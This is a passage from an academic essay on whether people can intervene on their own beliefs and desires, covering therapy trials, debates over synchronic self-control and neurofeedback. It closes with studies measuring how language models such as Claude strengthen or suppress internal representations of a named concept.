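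Hieronymi's argument has no such restriction. She also thinks that every belief involves commitment, but she means commitment to its truth, which the belief about the salt involves too. Kendler and Woodward need commitment to mean binding oneself to live in a certain way. People can decide to live by a principle without being sure that it is true, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally count this kind of commitment as action, not belief.

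The reply works best for beliefs about oneself. When Robert thinks "I'm not going to be a drinker", he is both forming an intention and making a prediction. He can form the intention by deciding, and having it gives him some evidence that the prediction is true. Rik Peels describes an extreme case in which a perfect mind-reader promises you $10 if you come to believe within a minute that you will get $10. Believing it makes it true, so you can believe it for the money without ignoring the evidence. Robert's resolution gives him weaker evidence, since people break resolutions. If he had already broken several, he would have reason to doubt this one.

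Moral beliefs don't become true in this way. Jill can commit herself never to use drugs near her daughter, but the commitment doesn't make it wrong to do so. If she isn't already convinced that it is wrong, she has to find a reason that convinces her.

Religious thinkers have long disagreed about whether the will can produce religious belief. Aquinas held that the will can make the intellect assent when the evidence doesn't compel it. Robert Holcot, a fourteenth-century Dominican, replied that anyone can tell from experience that this is impossible. Pascal told people who wanted to believe but couldn't that they should attend mass and take holy water, which is managerial control. Roseann's convent could have worked in the same way. She could decide to take her vows, but faith would have to come from something she found there.

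So Kendler and Woodward's reply is partly right. People can often adopt the commitment by deciding to, and it can then change their beliefs by changing their evidence or surroundings. That is enough for self-intervention if the commitment has an independent source, but it doesn't show that people can adopt the beliefs just by deciding to.

### What therapy trials can show

Patients in cognitive behavioural therapy learn to test the beliefs that keep them unwell. A depressed man who thinks that nobody wants to see him might write down the evidence for and against this, then invite a friend for coffee and see what happens. He has an extrinsic reason to examine the belief, because he wants to feel better, but the friend's answer bears on whether the belief is true. He is therefore using both of Hieronymi's kinds of control.

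The treatment helps. Researchers measure its effect by dividing the difference between the average symptom scores of treated and comparison patients by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. Kendler and Woodward cite a 2013 meta-analysis of the therapy for adult depression by Pim Cuijpers and colleagues, who found an average effect of 0.71, though only 0.53 in the better studies. In a larger analysis of 409 trials, published in *World Psychiatry* in 2023, Cuijpers and colleagues put the effect at 0.79 compared with control conditions such as usual care or a waiting list. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.79 means that the average treated patient did better than nearly four in five comparison patients. But the therapy's advantage over other psychotherapies was only 0.06, which is a reason to doubt that its particular way of challenging beliefs accounts for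 most of the benefit.

Some studies have measured the beliefs themselves. In *The effects of cognitive behavior therapy for adult depression on dysfunctional thinking*, Ioana Cristea and colleagues (2015) pooled 26 trials and found that cognitive behavior therapy reduced negative thinking by 0.50 standard deviations compared with control groups. Trials with larger effects on thinking tended to have larger effects on depression. But the therapy didn't change thinking significantly more than other psychotherapies did.

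In *A component analysis of cognitive-behavioral treatment for depression*, Neil Jacobson and colleagues (1996) randomly assigned 150 patients to the full therapy, a version that left out work on deeper beliefs, or a version that only helped them become more active. The full therapy worked no better than either of the others. But the patients who were only helped to become more active changed their negative thinking just as much as those who had the full therapy. So the trial doesn't show that beliefs are unimportant, because a man who invites a friend for coffee may learn from the visit that a negative belief is wrong, whether or not a therapist has discussed it with him.

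It is therefore unclear whether changes in belief cause the improvement in mood. Beliefs and mood improve together, but a better mood can also make a person's beliefs less gloomy. Researchers may also be measuring the wrong beliefs. Hyland attributes depression and anxiety to implicit beliefs rather than to conscious thoughts. If he is right, a patient could sincerely reject the statement "nobody wants to see me" on a questionnaire while the implicit belief remained unchanged.

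Even a trial that settled this would not show whether people can intervene on their own beliefs. Random assignment determines who gets therapy rather than what they believe, and therapy often changes several things at once. More importantly, the therapist starts the change, just as the professor does by announcing a new room.

Patients who keep using the techniques on their own would be better evidence. But if they examine their beliefs only when they feel low, they are regulating themselves in the ordinary way, as Emma does with her music. Researchers would need to record whether some patients use the techniques for reasons unrelated to their mood, such as a promise to a daughter.

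## Judging claims to control one's strongest desire

If Jill wanted cocaine more than she wanted to keep a promise to her daughter, making the promise might not have helped her. Desires don't depend on evidence the way beliefs do, so she could come to want cocaine less without first learning any new fact. But she must have wanted to do whatever she did against her craving, and it is hard to see how she could have wanted that enough to do it while she wanted the drug more.

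People can avoid this difficulty by planning before the desire arises. Philosophers have therefore concentrated on synchronic self-control, which is resisting a desire at the very time when it is one's strongest. Watzl, in *Self-control, attention, and how to live without special motivational powers*, gives the example of Christina, who sees cookies in a shop window on her way home from an exhausting day at work. She has planned to go for a run and then eat a salad, and she still believes that she should. But right now she would rather have a cookie. The puzzle, much as Haas, in *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, sets it out, is that three claims about her can't all be true:

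1. If people do anything intentionally, they do what they most want to do, as long as they believe they are free to do it.
2. At this moment Christina most wants to eat a cookie, and she believes she is free to.
3. She intentionally refrains.

If we drop the second claim, she has nothing to control, because she already wants the run more. If we keep it, she seems unable to resist.

"Most wants" here refers to motivational strength, meaning how strongly a desire disposes someone to act, rather than to what the person thinks best. Some economists define preferences by choices, so if Christina walks on, she must have preferred the run. That removes the puzzle, but only by making it true by definition that nobody can resist what they most want, whatever their minds are like. Watzl replies that preferences are supposed to explain choices, which a summary of choices can't do. That seems right,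 but anyone who thinks Christina resisted her strongest desire still needs a way to tell which desire was strongest other than seeing which one she acted on.

The first claim is also false as it stands. Mele (2013), in *Self-control, motivational strength, and exposure therapy*, describes Ann, who is pedalling an exercise bike, reading an email and listening to the radio, all intentionally. She can't want to do each of these more than the other two. Mele suggests instead that anyone who acts intentionally is at least trying to do what they are most strongly motivated to do at the time. Ann most wants to do all three together. This version also lets people do other things intentionally while doing what they most want, which Mele's own solution requires.

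### Control that is not an action

Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith argued in the 1990s that people can control themselves without doing anything intentionally. Their example is an Arnold Lobel children's story in which Frog and Toad can't stop eating cookies. On their solution, as Sripada (2012) explains it in *How is Willpower Possible?*, Frog and Toad want health for its own sake more than they want pleasure. But the sight and smell of the cookies make the pleasure so vivid that, for now, they want to eat cookies more than they want to stop. Then they find themselves picturing the cookies as lumps of fat curdling in their stomachs, and they no longer want to eat more.

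If Frog had deliberately called up this picture, he would have needed a motive, and the puzzle would have returned. On Kennett and Smith's account, the picture just comes to him because he is disposed to have such thoughts at such times. He may have trained himself to have them.

One objection to Kennett and Smith's account is that it makes resisting temptation look like luck. A sudden stomach ache would also have stopped Christina from eating a cookie, and nobody would call that self-control. Kennett and Smith can answer that Frog's thoughts, unlike the stomach ache, come from a reliable disposition. Watzl is still dissatisfied, because people can direct their attention on purpose, as when someone picks out the flute in an orchestra and keeps listening to it.

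Sripada also thinks self-control can be deliberate, and he cites several dozen brain-imaging studies in support. Volunteers looked at frightening or disgusting pictures. Just before each picture, they received a signal either to calm their reaction, for instance by reinterpreting the scene, or simply to look. Greater activity in a network of mainly prefrontal regions predicted milder negative feelings, weaker bodily signs of arousal and less activity in regions involved in emotion. The volunteers could hardly have calmed their reactions on the right trials without doing so on purpose.

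These studies are good evidence that people can deliberately change how they react, but they don't settle the puzzle. They measured feelings, so Sripada has to assume that desires change with them. A volunteer who wants to follow the instructions may also have no stronger desire at the time, so she may not be resisting what she most wants. According to Mele, Kennett herself had accepted by 2001 that synchronic self-control can be an action.

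Even when Kennett and Smith are right about how someone resists a desire, the case may not be a self-intervention. Suppose the picture of curdled fat comes to Frog when, and only when, his desire for cookies gets strong enough. His desire then triggers its own correction, as cold triggers a heater, which is ordinary self-regulation. The case would be different if the picture came more readily on days when he had been thinking about his health, because it would then come partly from something other than the desire.

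### A small action with a motive of its own

Mele (1998) criticised Kennett and Smith's solution and argued that people can exercise this sort of control actively. In his best-known example, Ian is watching golf on television, although he thinks he should be painting the shed. He wants to keep watching more than he wants to paint, but he tells himself to get up, and he does.

Ian can give himself this order without missing a shot, so his desire to give it doesn't compete directly with his desire to watch. It competes only with any desire he has not to give the order, which may be weak. Once he has given it, his attention may turn to the shed, or his habit of obeying himself may take effect. In either case, his desire to paint then becomes stronger than his desire to watch.

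Ian would give the order for the sake of painting and hold back for the sake of watching. Since he wants to watch more than he wants to paint, we would expect him to want to hold back more than he wants to give the order, but he doesn't. Mele answers that a desire for an end doesn't always pass on its full strength to the desire for the means, because some prospects are more vivid than others. When Ian thinks of giving the order, he may picture his wife's surprise at the freshly painted shed and hardly think of the golf he would miss.

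In *The Mismatch Problem*, Altehenger (2021) argues that a mismatch problem undermines Mele's solution and that dividing the mind avoids the problem. Mele's explanation seems possible for one afternoon but is less convincing as a general account of self-control, because temptations are usually more vivid than the reasons for resisting them. Sripada adds that we normally expect someone exercising willpower to take more into account, whereas Ian succeeds by overlooking some of the drawbacks.

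Sripada's main objection is that Mele can't explain the most demanding kind of willpower. Sripada imagines Mike, who has been afraid of dogs since a Labrador bit him as a child. Mike is visiting his boss when a Labrador comes in and paws at his legs. For several minutes he wants to flee more than anything else, yet he makes himself stay on the sofa. According to Sripada, Mele has to say that Mike at least starts to flee, because on Mele's view people exercise self-control only while taking some action on the desire they are resisting.

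Mele replies that he holds this only about cases like Ian's, in which the person is already giving in. He describes Fred, who is holding a cookie and most wants to eat it but hasn't begun. Because it takes time to get from wanting to moving, a driver about to turn left can stop if a dog runs into the road. Fred may likewise be able to stop himself by telling himself to. But if he succeeds, eating the cookie is no longer what he most wants.

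The remaining disagreement is therefore narrower than Sripada suggests. Sripada and Mele both think people can act against their strongest desire, but on Mele's view a successful act soon changes which desire is strongest. Haas agrees that Sripada overstates the limits of Mele's view, but she thinks that view still can't explain how Mike holds out for minutes. Mele says he is open to the idea that a weaker desire could sometimes win, if the processes that turn desires into actions are biased in its favour.

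It is hard to judge between them from the story, because Sripada stipulates that Mike's strongest desire is to flee. A real Mike might be terrified and still want to impress his boss more than he wants to flee.

### Two motivational systems

Sripada's solution is a divided-mind account, in which self-control involves two motivational systems and one can act against the other. The deliberative system weighs reasons and produces desires that fit the person's judgement about what to do. The emotional system includes fear, hunger and cravings, which arise automatically and often persist after the person has judged that acting on them would be a mistake.

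Only the deliberative system can use willpower. Whether Mike uses it depends on the balance of desires within that system, where the desire to stay is strongest. His fear may be stronger than any of those desires, but it doesn't affect whether he uses willpower.

The fear might still overwhelm his attempt to resist, or make him run before he has thought about it. Someone who has often failed to resist pie may also decide not to try, because he wants to avoid the struggle. Sripada says that this wish, which belongs to the deliberative system, motivates his decision, rather than the craving itself.

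Sripada compares willpower to a forklift to explain how the weaker desire can win. The driver needs only enough motivation to press a button, and the machine does the lifting. Sripada uses the example of Sally to answer the objection that a desire with such a machine at its disposal is really the stronger one. Sally resists a slice of pie on Monday. On Tuesday someone slips her a pill that weakens the brain circuits she uses to control herself, and she gives in. Her desire to keep to her diet is just as strong on both days, so we shouldn't count the power of those circuits as part of the desire's strength. The example is a convincing reason to treat the two as separate variables, but it doesn't show that real people have two motivational systems.

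Richard Holton divides the mind differently, distinguishing resolutions from the inclinations that threaten them, and thinks willpower serves resolutions. His account fits Jill, who may have resolved to quit without weighing up her life as a whole. Sripada believes that people resolve to do something only if they judge that it is the thing to do, but Holton denies this.

Sripada looks for evidence in exposure therapy, a treatment for anxiety in which patients repeatedly face what they fear. He describes Paul, who is so afraid of heights that he turned down his dream job because he could reach the office only by a glass lift. In weekly one-hour sessions, his therapist keeps his distress at around 70 to 80 out of 100. Paul has to let himself feel the fear without backing away. After a dozen sessions, he puts on a harness and climbs down the fire escape of a 20-storey building. Sripada thinks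 Paul's strongest desire throughout these sessions is to get away.

Mele denies that this evidence undermines his view. Distress is a poor measure of motivation, since a patient in a dentist's chair can be in great pain and still want most of all to have the tooth out. Paul's refusal of the job shows that fear used to determine what he did. It doesn't show that the desire to get away is still his strongest when he has chosen treatment and a therapist is encouraging him.

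Sripada also argues that people use willpower to support their judgement against temptation, never the reverse. If Mele were right, a man who wanted cake less than he wanted to keep to his diet could overcome his better judgement by ordering himself to eat the cake, which Sripada finds bizarre. But people do talk themselves out of resolutions by saying that one slice won't matter. Sripada could reply that this is persuasion and not willpower, but Ian's order to himself was also a kind of persuasion, so the asymmetry is weaker evidence against Mele than it seems.

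### Weakening a desire or blocking it

The divided-mind account allows for two ways of resisting a desire, which Altehenger distinguishes in *Deliberative Agency, Self-Control, and the Divided Mind*. A dieter can think of a donut as a lump of fat until she wants it less, or she can stop her desire from leading to action while it stays as strong as before. To illustrate how a desire could keep its strength without having any effect, Sripada points out that a fragile vase is just as fragile when wrapped in packaging.

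Altehenger uses the distinction to answer Jay Wallace, who argued that if the strongest desire always determines what we do, we are bystanders to our own actions. He thought we could then only manipulate our desires from outside, for example by taking a cold shower, and hope for the best. Altehenger replies that desires in the deliberative system normally help people act on their judgement, so an action they cause can still be the person's own. She notes that one could accept this and still think self-control always works by changing the strength of desires. So the existence of two systems doesn't show whether blocking ever happens.

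A dieter who resists a donut may have made herself want it less, or she may only have blocked her desire from leading to action. Only the first is an intervention on her desire. Blocking changes the connection between her desire and her action but leaves the desire as it was, much as tying Odysseus to the mast left his. Blocking could still be evidence for independent parts, provided that whatever does the blocking has a source separate from the desire. But if Mike's heroic effort on the sofa only blocked his desire, it is not an example of someone changing what he wants.

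In a later paper, *The Atoms of Self-Control*, Sripada breaks such efforts down into brief mental acts, which he calls cognitive control actions. He proposes that a craving or a fear affects behaviour through a stream of momentary responses, such as a pull on attention or a thought that comes to mind. Someone exercising self-control deals with these one after another, which takes skill to do well. On this account, Mike controls his fear for several minutes by repeatedly stopping small impulses before they affect his behaviour, rather than by making a single long effort.

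This account makes it easier to understand how Mike can go on resisting, and why one lapse of concentration could make him give in. The puzzle remains because each small act still needs a motive, though the motive may not have to be very strong if the act is brief and easy. The account may also require less division in the mind than Sripada's earlier one, since a person can stop a momentary pull on her attention while reading a dull report, when no powerful emotion is involved.

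### Attention without a divided will

Watzl thinks people can resist their strongest desire without having two motivational systems. He treats attention as a way of ordering mental states by priority. Christina may see the cookies, feel hungry and remember her planned run all at once, but these take up different amounts of her attention. His argument has four steps, which for her come to this:

1. Her preference for a cookie leads to her eating one by way of her attention.
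2. She can prefer a cookie to a run while also preferring that the cookies take up less of her attention.
3. If she acts on this preference about attention, she can intentionally break the link between wanting a cookie and eating one.
4. If she does so because she judges the run to be better, she has intentionally exercised synchronic self-control.

To support the first step, Watzl cites an experiment by Krajbich, Armel and Rangel in which people chose between two images. How long participants looked at each image largely predicted their choice, and a large effect remained after the researchers controlled for how much participants liked the images. A review of more than 65 studies by Orquin and Loose also concluded that attention plays an active part in decision-making.

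For the second step, Watzl imagines a shopper who wants a cookie more than she wants laundry detergent. Her eyes keep going to the cookies, but she would prefer to look for the detergent because she hasn't found it yet. This is an ordinary case, and she doesn't need a second motivational system to look away. Since attention comes before movement, Christina can also look away before she takes a step towards the shop, so Watzl can allow for the kind of willpower that Sripada accused Mele of leaving out.

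Watzl illustrates the argument with Walter Mischel's studies of children who could eat one treat now or wait and get two. Children gave up sooner if the experimenter encouraged them to keep reminding themselves of the two treats to come. They waited longer if they sang songs in their heads, thought about something fun, concentrated on a cookie's shape or imagined it as a UFO with raisins for aliens. This is good evidence that attention controls how long children wait, but the experimenters suggested the strategies, and waiting times alone don't show whether the children wanted the treat less.

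Watzl also explains why self-control feels hard. People can easily choose the wrong thing to attend to, and the temptation keeps drawing their attention back. They may also sense that they are missing out. If he is right, a feeling of struggle isn't much evidence that two systems are in conflict.

However, a version of Mele's problem remains. If Christina prefers the cookie, it is unclear why she would prefer to focus her attention on the run, or why she would act on that preference. Watzl says she can form it from the reasons she already sees for running. This explains how she could have the preference, but not why it would be strong enough to act on while the cookies hold her attention. He admits that attempts often fail and that success takes skill.

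Paul is a harder case for Watzl than Christina. His therapist has told him to go on feeling his fear, so he can't just think about something else. If he gives the drop below him as much attention as ever and still climbs down, something other than a shift of attention must keep him from fleeing. Watzl could reply that Paul feels the fear but gives priority to the next step of the fire escape. We would have to measure Paul's attention during the climb to test this reply.

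### Several systems and one winner

Haas denies that anyone can resist their strongest desire, though she accepts that the mind has several systems for making decisions. She draws on research that distinguishes at least three. A hardwired system makes people automatically approach good things and avoid bad ones. A deliberative system compares possible future actions, as when a chess player thinks several moves ahead. A habitual system stores how well each action has turned out before, so a Londoner can take the best way home without thinking about alternatives.

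Researchers can tell deliberation from habit by making a reward less attractive, for instance by overfeeding an animal with the food it has been working for. An animal that then stops working for the food was probably using the deliberative system, while one that carries on was probably acting from habit.

Haas favours a proposal for settling disagreements between the systems, in which each system partly evaluates the options and estimates how accurate its predictions are for the problem at hand. The system with the highest estimated accuracy then takes over and the others drop out, regardless of which one assigned the highest value to an option.

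An example with invented numbers shows why this rules out synchronic self-control. Suppose a smoker's habitual system gives smoking a value of 8, and her deliberative system gives not smoking a value of 6. If the estimated accuracy is 70% for the habitual system and 80% for the deliberative one, the deliberative system is selected and she doesn't smoke. Sripada might say that a weaker desire has beaten a stronger one. Haas would say that the value of 8 no longer counted once the deliberative system was selected, so the smoker had no stronger desire left to resist. If the estimate for the habitual system had been 90%, she would have smoked, and her deliberative system could not have changed the decision.

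Haas criticises Sripada for giving no rule for resolving conflicts between his two systems. Without one, she says, Sally could decide both to eat the pie and not to eat it. Haas is right to ask for a rule, but her own conclusion depends partly on how she redefines desire. If the strongest desire is whatever the winning system values most, people nearly always act on it, much as they always do what they prefer if we define preferences by choices.

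Haas's claim that the losing systems drop out of the competition is more substantial, and experiments could test it. Mike's continuing urge to flee seems to count against it, though Haas could say that Mike still feels afraid after his fear has stopped competing for control. She also notes that researchers have proposed other rules for choosing between the systems, and that the systems can influence one another before they compete.

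Her conclusion still allows a good deal of self-control. She thinks people can control very strong desires in the moment, and can do it better if they understand how their own decisions work. The smoker will also have to decide again when someone next offers her a cigarette. If she can make deliberation more likely to determine what she does then, she has a useful kind of control even though she never overcomes her strongest desire.

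Haas and Watzl cite science to support opposite pictures of the mind. Haas says researchers broadly agree that people have several decision systems, and rejects single-system views as contrary to the evidence. Watzl cites psychologists who think self-control comes from a single system that combines information from many parts of the brain. The two pictures may be less opposed than they look, since the brain could calculate values in several ways and then combine the results in one decision.

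### What this means for independent parts

The answers to the puzzle don't divide neatly into those that allow self-control and have a divided mind, and those that do without both.

| Account | Motivational or decision systems | Can someone act against a desire while it is strongest? |
|---|---|---|
| Kennett and Smith | One | No, but thoughts that arise unbidden can weaken it |
| Mele | One | Yes, though success normally makes another desire strongest |
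| Sripada | Two | Yes, even for a long time |
| Watzl | One | Yes, by redirecting attention |
| Haas | At least three | No, though people can control very strong desires |

If Haas is right, having several systems isn't enough for synchronic self-control. A critic of Kendler and Woodward could point out that a mind might have many parts, none of which can act on another in the way Kendler and Woodward need. If Watzl is right, synchronic self-control doesn't require more than one motivational system, so even a convincing example of someone resisting her strongest desire wouldn't show that her will is divided.

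Kendler and Woodward claim less than Sripada does, however, since they need only capacities that are partly independent. Watzl himself writes that models of agency need attention "as an independent factor", but he means that attention can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. Kendler and Woodward need a source of change that is separate from the causes already acting on the craving, and attention can be irreducible without being separate in that way.

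Attention often depends heavily on craving. Watzl mentions experiments in which people named the colour a word was printed in. People with an addiction were slower and made more mistakes than others when the word was related to drugs, because its meaning drew their attention. If Jill's attention simply followed her craving, it would be just another step by which wanting cocaine leads her to use it.

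In Watzl's account, we should look for independence in whatever redirects attention, such as Ben's promise to his sister. Christina's judgement that she should run could also redirect her attention. It would be independent enough for Kendler and Woodward if it had its own causes and didn't merely vary with her appetite. This requires at least two states in her that can vary separately, but both could belong to a single motivational system.

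The non-unitary view is easier to defend, but less surprising, if it requires only that a person have two desires with partly separate causes. Almost everyone has such desires, and few philosophers who believe in a unified self would deny it.

Kendler and Woodward could accept Haas's conclusion. Their argument requires only that people sometimes intervene on their own mental states, even if they never do so on a desire while it is their strongest. After her daughter walked in, Jill's craving may have been only her second strongest desire. If her attachment to her daughter then made the craving fade, Jill could still have intervened on it.

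### What people change when they resist

A few experiments have measured craving or the value people place on food while they try to control themselves. In *Prefrontal–striatal pathway underlies cognitive regulation of craving*, Hedy Kober and colleagues (2010) scanned the brains of 21 cigarette smokers while showing them pictures of cigarettes and fattening food. Before each picture, the smokers were told to think about either the immediate experience of consuming the item or the long-term consequences. When they thought about the long-term consequences, they reported less craving, prefrontal regions involved in control were more active, and the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, was less active.

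This is better evidence about desire than a study that records only what people choose, because the smokers rated their craving directly. They could probably guess which answers the researchers expected, but the change in the ventral striatum makes it less likely that they were only giving those answers. It is less clear how far they lowered their craving below its usual level. Thinking about the pleasure of a cigarette may have raised it on the other trials, which would account for part of the difference. The smokers also didn't have to turn down a cigarette, so the experiment doesn't show whether weaker craving led to less smoking.

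In *Self-control in decision-making involves modulation of the vmPFC valuation system* (2009), Todd Hare and colleagues asked 37 dieters to rate foods for taste and for health, and then to choose between each food and one they had rated as neutral. The researchers classed the 19 who often turned down tasty but unhealthy food as good at self-control, and the other 18 as poor at it.

In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, tracked how much the dieters valued each food when they chose. This activity reflected only taste in dieters with poor self-control, but both taste and health in those with good self-control. When dieters with good self-control turned down a tasty, unhealthy food, they therefore seem to have valued it less overall, rather than valuing it as much as ever and blocking the desire. This fits the views of Mele and Watzl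 better than Sripada's idea of blocking. But the dieters were not assigned to be good or bad at self-control, so the two groups may have cared about different things from the start.

Hare and colleagues (2011) therefore changed what people attended to. In *Focusing attention on the health aspects of foods changes value signals in vmPFC and improves dietary choice*, 33 people decided whether they would eat various foods. The researchers sometimes asked them to consider how healthy each food was, sometimes to consider how tasty it was, and sometimes to decide as they normally would. When they considered health, they made healthier choices, and their brain activity reflected the healthiness of the food more strongly.

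Because the same people received different instructions at different times, this is stronger evidence that attention changes choice. It also suggests that attention changes how much people value a food before they choose it. But people could value a food less either because their desire for its taste weakens or because they give more weight to a reason against eating it. Someone who thinks about health may find chocolate cake just as tempting as before and still value it less overall.

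As with Jill, we need a separate measure of craving to tell these apart, and researchers have good reason to take one. *Association of Drug Cues and Craving With Drug Use and Relapse* (Vafaie and Kober, 2022) combined 237 studies with 51,788 participants and found that a one-unit increase in measures of craving and of responses to drug cues was associated with about twice the odds of later drug use or relapse. But this shows only that craving predicts drug use. To show that people can use less by making themselves crave less, researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen group to reduce their craving, track it, and see whether those whose craving fell were the ones who used less.

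Even that experiment would not show where the change came from. In two of the three laboratory studies of smokers, dieters and food choices, the researchers told participants what to think about and when. A person who intervenes on her own craving has to decide for herself when to begin, and her reason must be something other than the craving.

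## Measuring control over internal states in people and language models

In neurofeedback, subjects see a score computed from their own internal activity and are asked to change it. They choose what to think about, whereas the researchers who studied smokers and dieters chose for their participants. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong et al., 2025) describes a typical use of neurofeedback to reduce fear. A woman in a brain scanner might look at a picture of a scary spider while a computer records her brain activity, reduces it to a single number that stands for fear, and shows her the result. She tries to lower the number by any mental means she likes, such as imagining a lovely spider, and the next reading shows whether she succeeded.

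The picture has to stay the same, and she has to keep looking at it. If she shut her eyes, the number would probably fall, but only because she had changed what she saw, like the customer who leaves the bakery to get away from the smell.

Unlike Jill's story, neurofeedback gives separate evidence of the mental state. But the number is only an estimate, and it may reflect things other than fear.

### Faces and a green disk

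In *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region*, Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2016) used neurofeedback to change how much people liked certain faces. Participants first rated 400 faces from 1 to 10. They then rated faces again in a scanner, and the researchers used the scans to build a decoder for each person. The decoder estimated a rating from the pattern of activity in the cingulate cortex, a region on the inner side of each half of the brain.

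For the next three days, participants saw 15 faces that they had rated as neutral. After each face, they had to "somehow" regulate their brain activity to make a green disk as large as possible, and larger disks earned them more money. The researchers told them nothing else. For 12 participants, picked at random, the disk grew when their brain activity looked more like liking a face, and for another 12, when it looked more like disliking one. Six other people saw the same faces without neurofeedback.

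After training, the first 12 liked the faces more than before, the second 12 liked them less, and the other six hadn't changed their minds. None of the groups changed their ratings of 15 other neutral faces they hadn't seen during training. Money can't explain this result, because both trained groups earned more for larger disks but only one came to like the faces more.

Participants whose brain activity shifted further also changed their ratings more, with a correlation of 0.78, but part of that correlation reflects the difference between the two groups. When the researchers removed this difference by reversing the sign of one group's results, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the shift in brain activity accounted for about a third of the variation in rating changes.

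In interviews afterwards, none of the participants came close to working out what the disk measured. Even after the researchers explained it, participants could not guess better than chance which group they had been in.

This is a good intervention on liking by Woodward's standards, because random assignment made the direction of training independent of how participants already felt. But the researchers were the ones who intervened, since they chose which state to change and in which direction, and the participants brought about the change without knowing it. Debus would not count this as mental self-regulation either, because the participants were trying to make the disk bigger, not to change their opinion of the faces. The experiment does show that people can change their own likings by a method they can't describe and don't know they are using.

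Ai Koizumi and colleagues applied the same method to fear, as the review *Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* describes. Participants first learned to fear certain images. As before, they then had to regulate their brain activity "somehow", and they received a large reward whenever it resembled the pattern for one of the feared images, though they didn't know that this was the target. Afterwards, their bodies reacted less strongly to that image.

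This is weaker evidence of control over a mental state than the study of faces. Repeatedly pairing the brain pattern with a reward may have reduced the fear by itself, and the review mentions no group that the researchers trained in the opposite direction. The method is also hard to use on patients because they already have the fear, whereas in the laboratory researchers can record the brain's response to an image before participants learn to fear it.

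### Controlling a single neuron

Neurofeedback can also target individual neurons. Ji-An and colleagues cite experiments, including one on people by Patel and colleagues in 2021, in which subjects learned to change the activity of one chosen neuron, even independently of its neighbours.

This seems to conflict with the comparison between a mind and a flask of gas, according to which Jill can make her craving fade but can't pick out a neuron and set its state. But the subjects in these experiments had an electrode and a display, which let them control a neuron they could not otherwise have told apart from the rest. Kendler and Woodward's claim that people cannot directly adjust their own neurobiology therefore needs a small qualification, but it still holds for Jill, who had no such equipment.

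Ji-An and colleagues note that neurofeedback subjects learn to control their brain activity more easily when the score depends on patterns their brains already tend to produce. They also note that the training usually takes hours or days, long enough for the connections between neurons to change.

### Trying not to think of a white bear

In 1987, Daniel Wegner and colleagues studied people who knew what they were supposed to control, unlike the subjects in the experiments above, who didn't know or knew it only as a number on a screen. They asked people to say aloud whatever came to mind while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. People kept thinking of the bear. When they were later free to think of it, they did so more often than people who had not first tried to suppress the thought.

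Telling people not to think of a white bear gives them a reason to avoid the thought, but it also mentions the bear, and they have to think of one to check that they aren't doing so. Ben would have the same trouble if forbidding himself cookies made him crave them more. To find out whether trying to suppress a thought has any effect, we therefore need to compare this instruction with another that also mentions the bear.

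Knowing the target is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. But we can't conclude that this knowledge hinders control, because Shibata's participants had three days of feedback and Wegner's had none.

### Thinking of aquariums while writing something else

Language models are programs that produce text one small piece at a time. For each piece, a model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers, and the last layer determines what it writes next. Researchers can record all these numbers. They can also force the model to write a particular sentence, which holds its visible behaviour fixed much more strictly than a person's, since a person in a scanner can still fidget or hold her breath.

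To find out how strongly a model represents a word such as "aquariums", researchers first record its activations when someone asks it to tell them about aquariums. They then subtract its average activations for the same request about other words. What remains is a direction in the space of possible activations. If v is that direction and a is the model's activations at some later moment, the score is

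score = (a · v) / (|a| × |v|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this score to test nine versions of Anthropic's language model Claude. He told each one to write out an unrelated sentence and either to think about a certain word while writing or not to think about it. On average, all nine represented the word more strongly when he told them to think about it than when he told them not to. Most still represented it more strongly than unrelated words when he told them not to think about it.

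Older, less capable models often showed a larger gap between the two instructions, so a larger gap is not simply a sign of greater ability. In newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, the word's representation had faded to its normal level by the last layer, so it could no longer affect the text. It was still above that level in the Claude 3 models, which Lindsey compares to a "motor impulse", as if these models were partly on the way to writing the word.

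Offering the model a reward for thinking about aquariums had much the same effect as directly asking it to think about them. Lindsey then checked whether any positive or negative phrase near the word would have this effect. He told the model that aquariums do or don't exist, and that he often or seldom thinks about them. He also tried "If I think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded". With these prompts, the gap between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or disappeared. The last prompt is the most informative, because it uses nearly the same words as the original offer, but the reward doesn't depend on what the model thinks about.

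Lindsey suspects that the mechanism is fairly simple. A model carries information about earlier words forward as it writes, so some trace of "aquariums" would be there anyway. The instruction may mark the word as worth attending to, using machinery that developed because people often ask models to write about a particular topic. He also notes that this kind of control may not require introspection. He tried only a few wordings, and the direction for a word may represent more than that word.

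### Arithmetic, citrus fruit and pictures

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude can hold a word in mind, and even do a short calculation, while copying an unrelated sentence. They read its activations with a tool that lists the words those activations make it more likely to produce, either immediately or later on. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, "orange" was at the top of the list in several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though the model wrote none of the calculation down.

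The target word almost never appeared when they gave no instruction. It appeared more often when they told the model to ignore it, which they compare to the white-bear effect, and more often still when they told the model to think about it. They also found that merely mentioning a word could make the model represent it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. Part of the difference between giving an instruction and giving none may therefore come from the mention, which makes that comparison weaker evidence of control.

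In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in an experiment with pictures. They showed a model an image and had it write a fixed sentence saying what the image was a photo of. They told it to either imagine a different object or not think about that object as it wrote, so both instructions mentioned the object. Across 150 objects, in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the later layers they measured, the model represented the object more strongly when told to imagine it than when told not to think about it. For an unrelated object that neither instruction mentioned, the figure was between 35% and 59%, with no consistent advantage for either instruction.

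Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, repeated Lindsey's task with 25 models whose activations anyone can inspect. They found that all of the models could strengthen a named concept and most could return it to its normal level.

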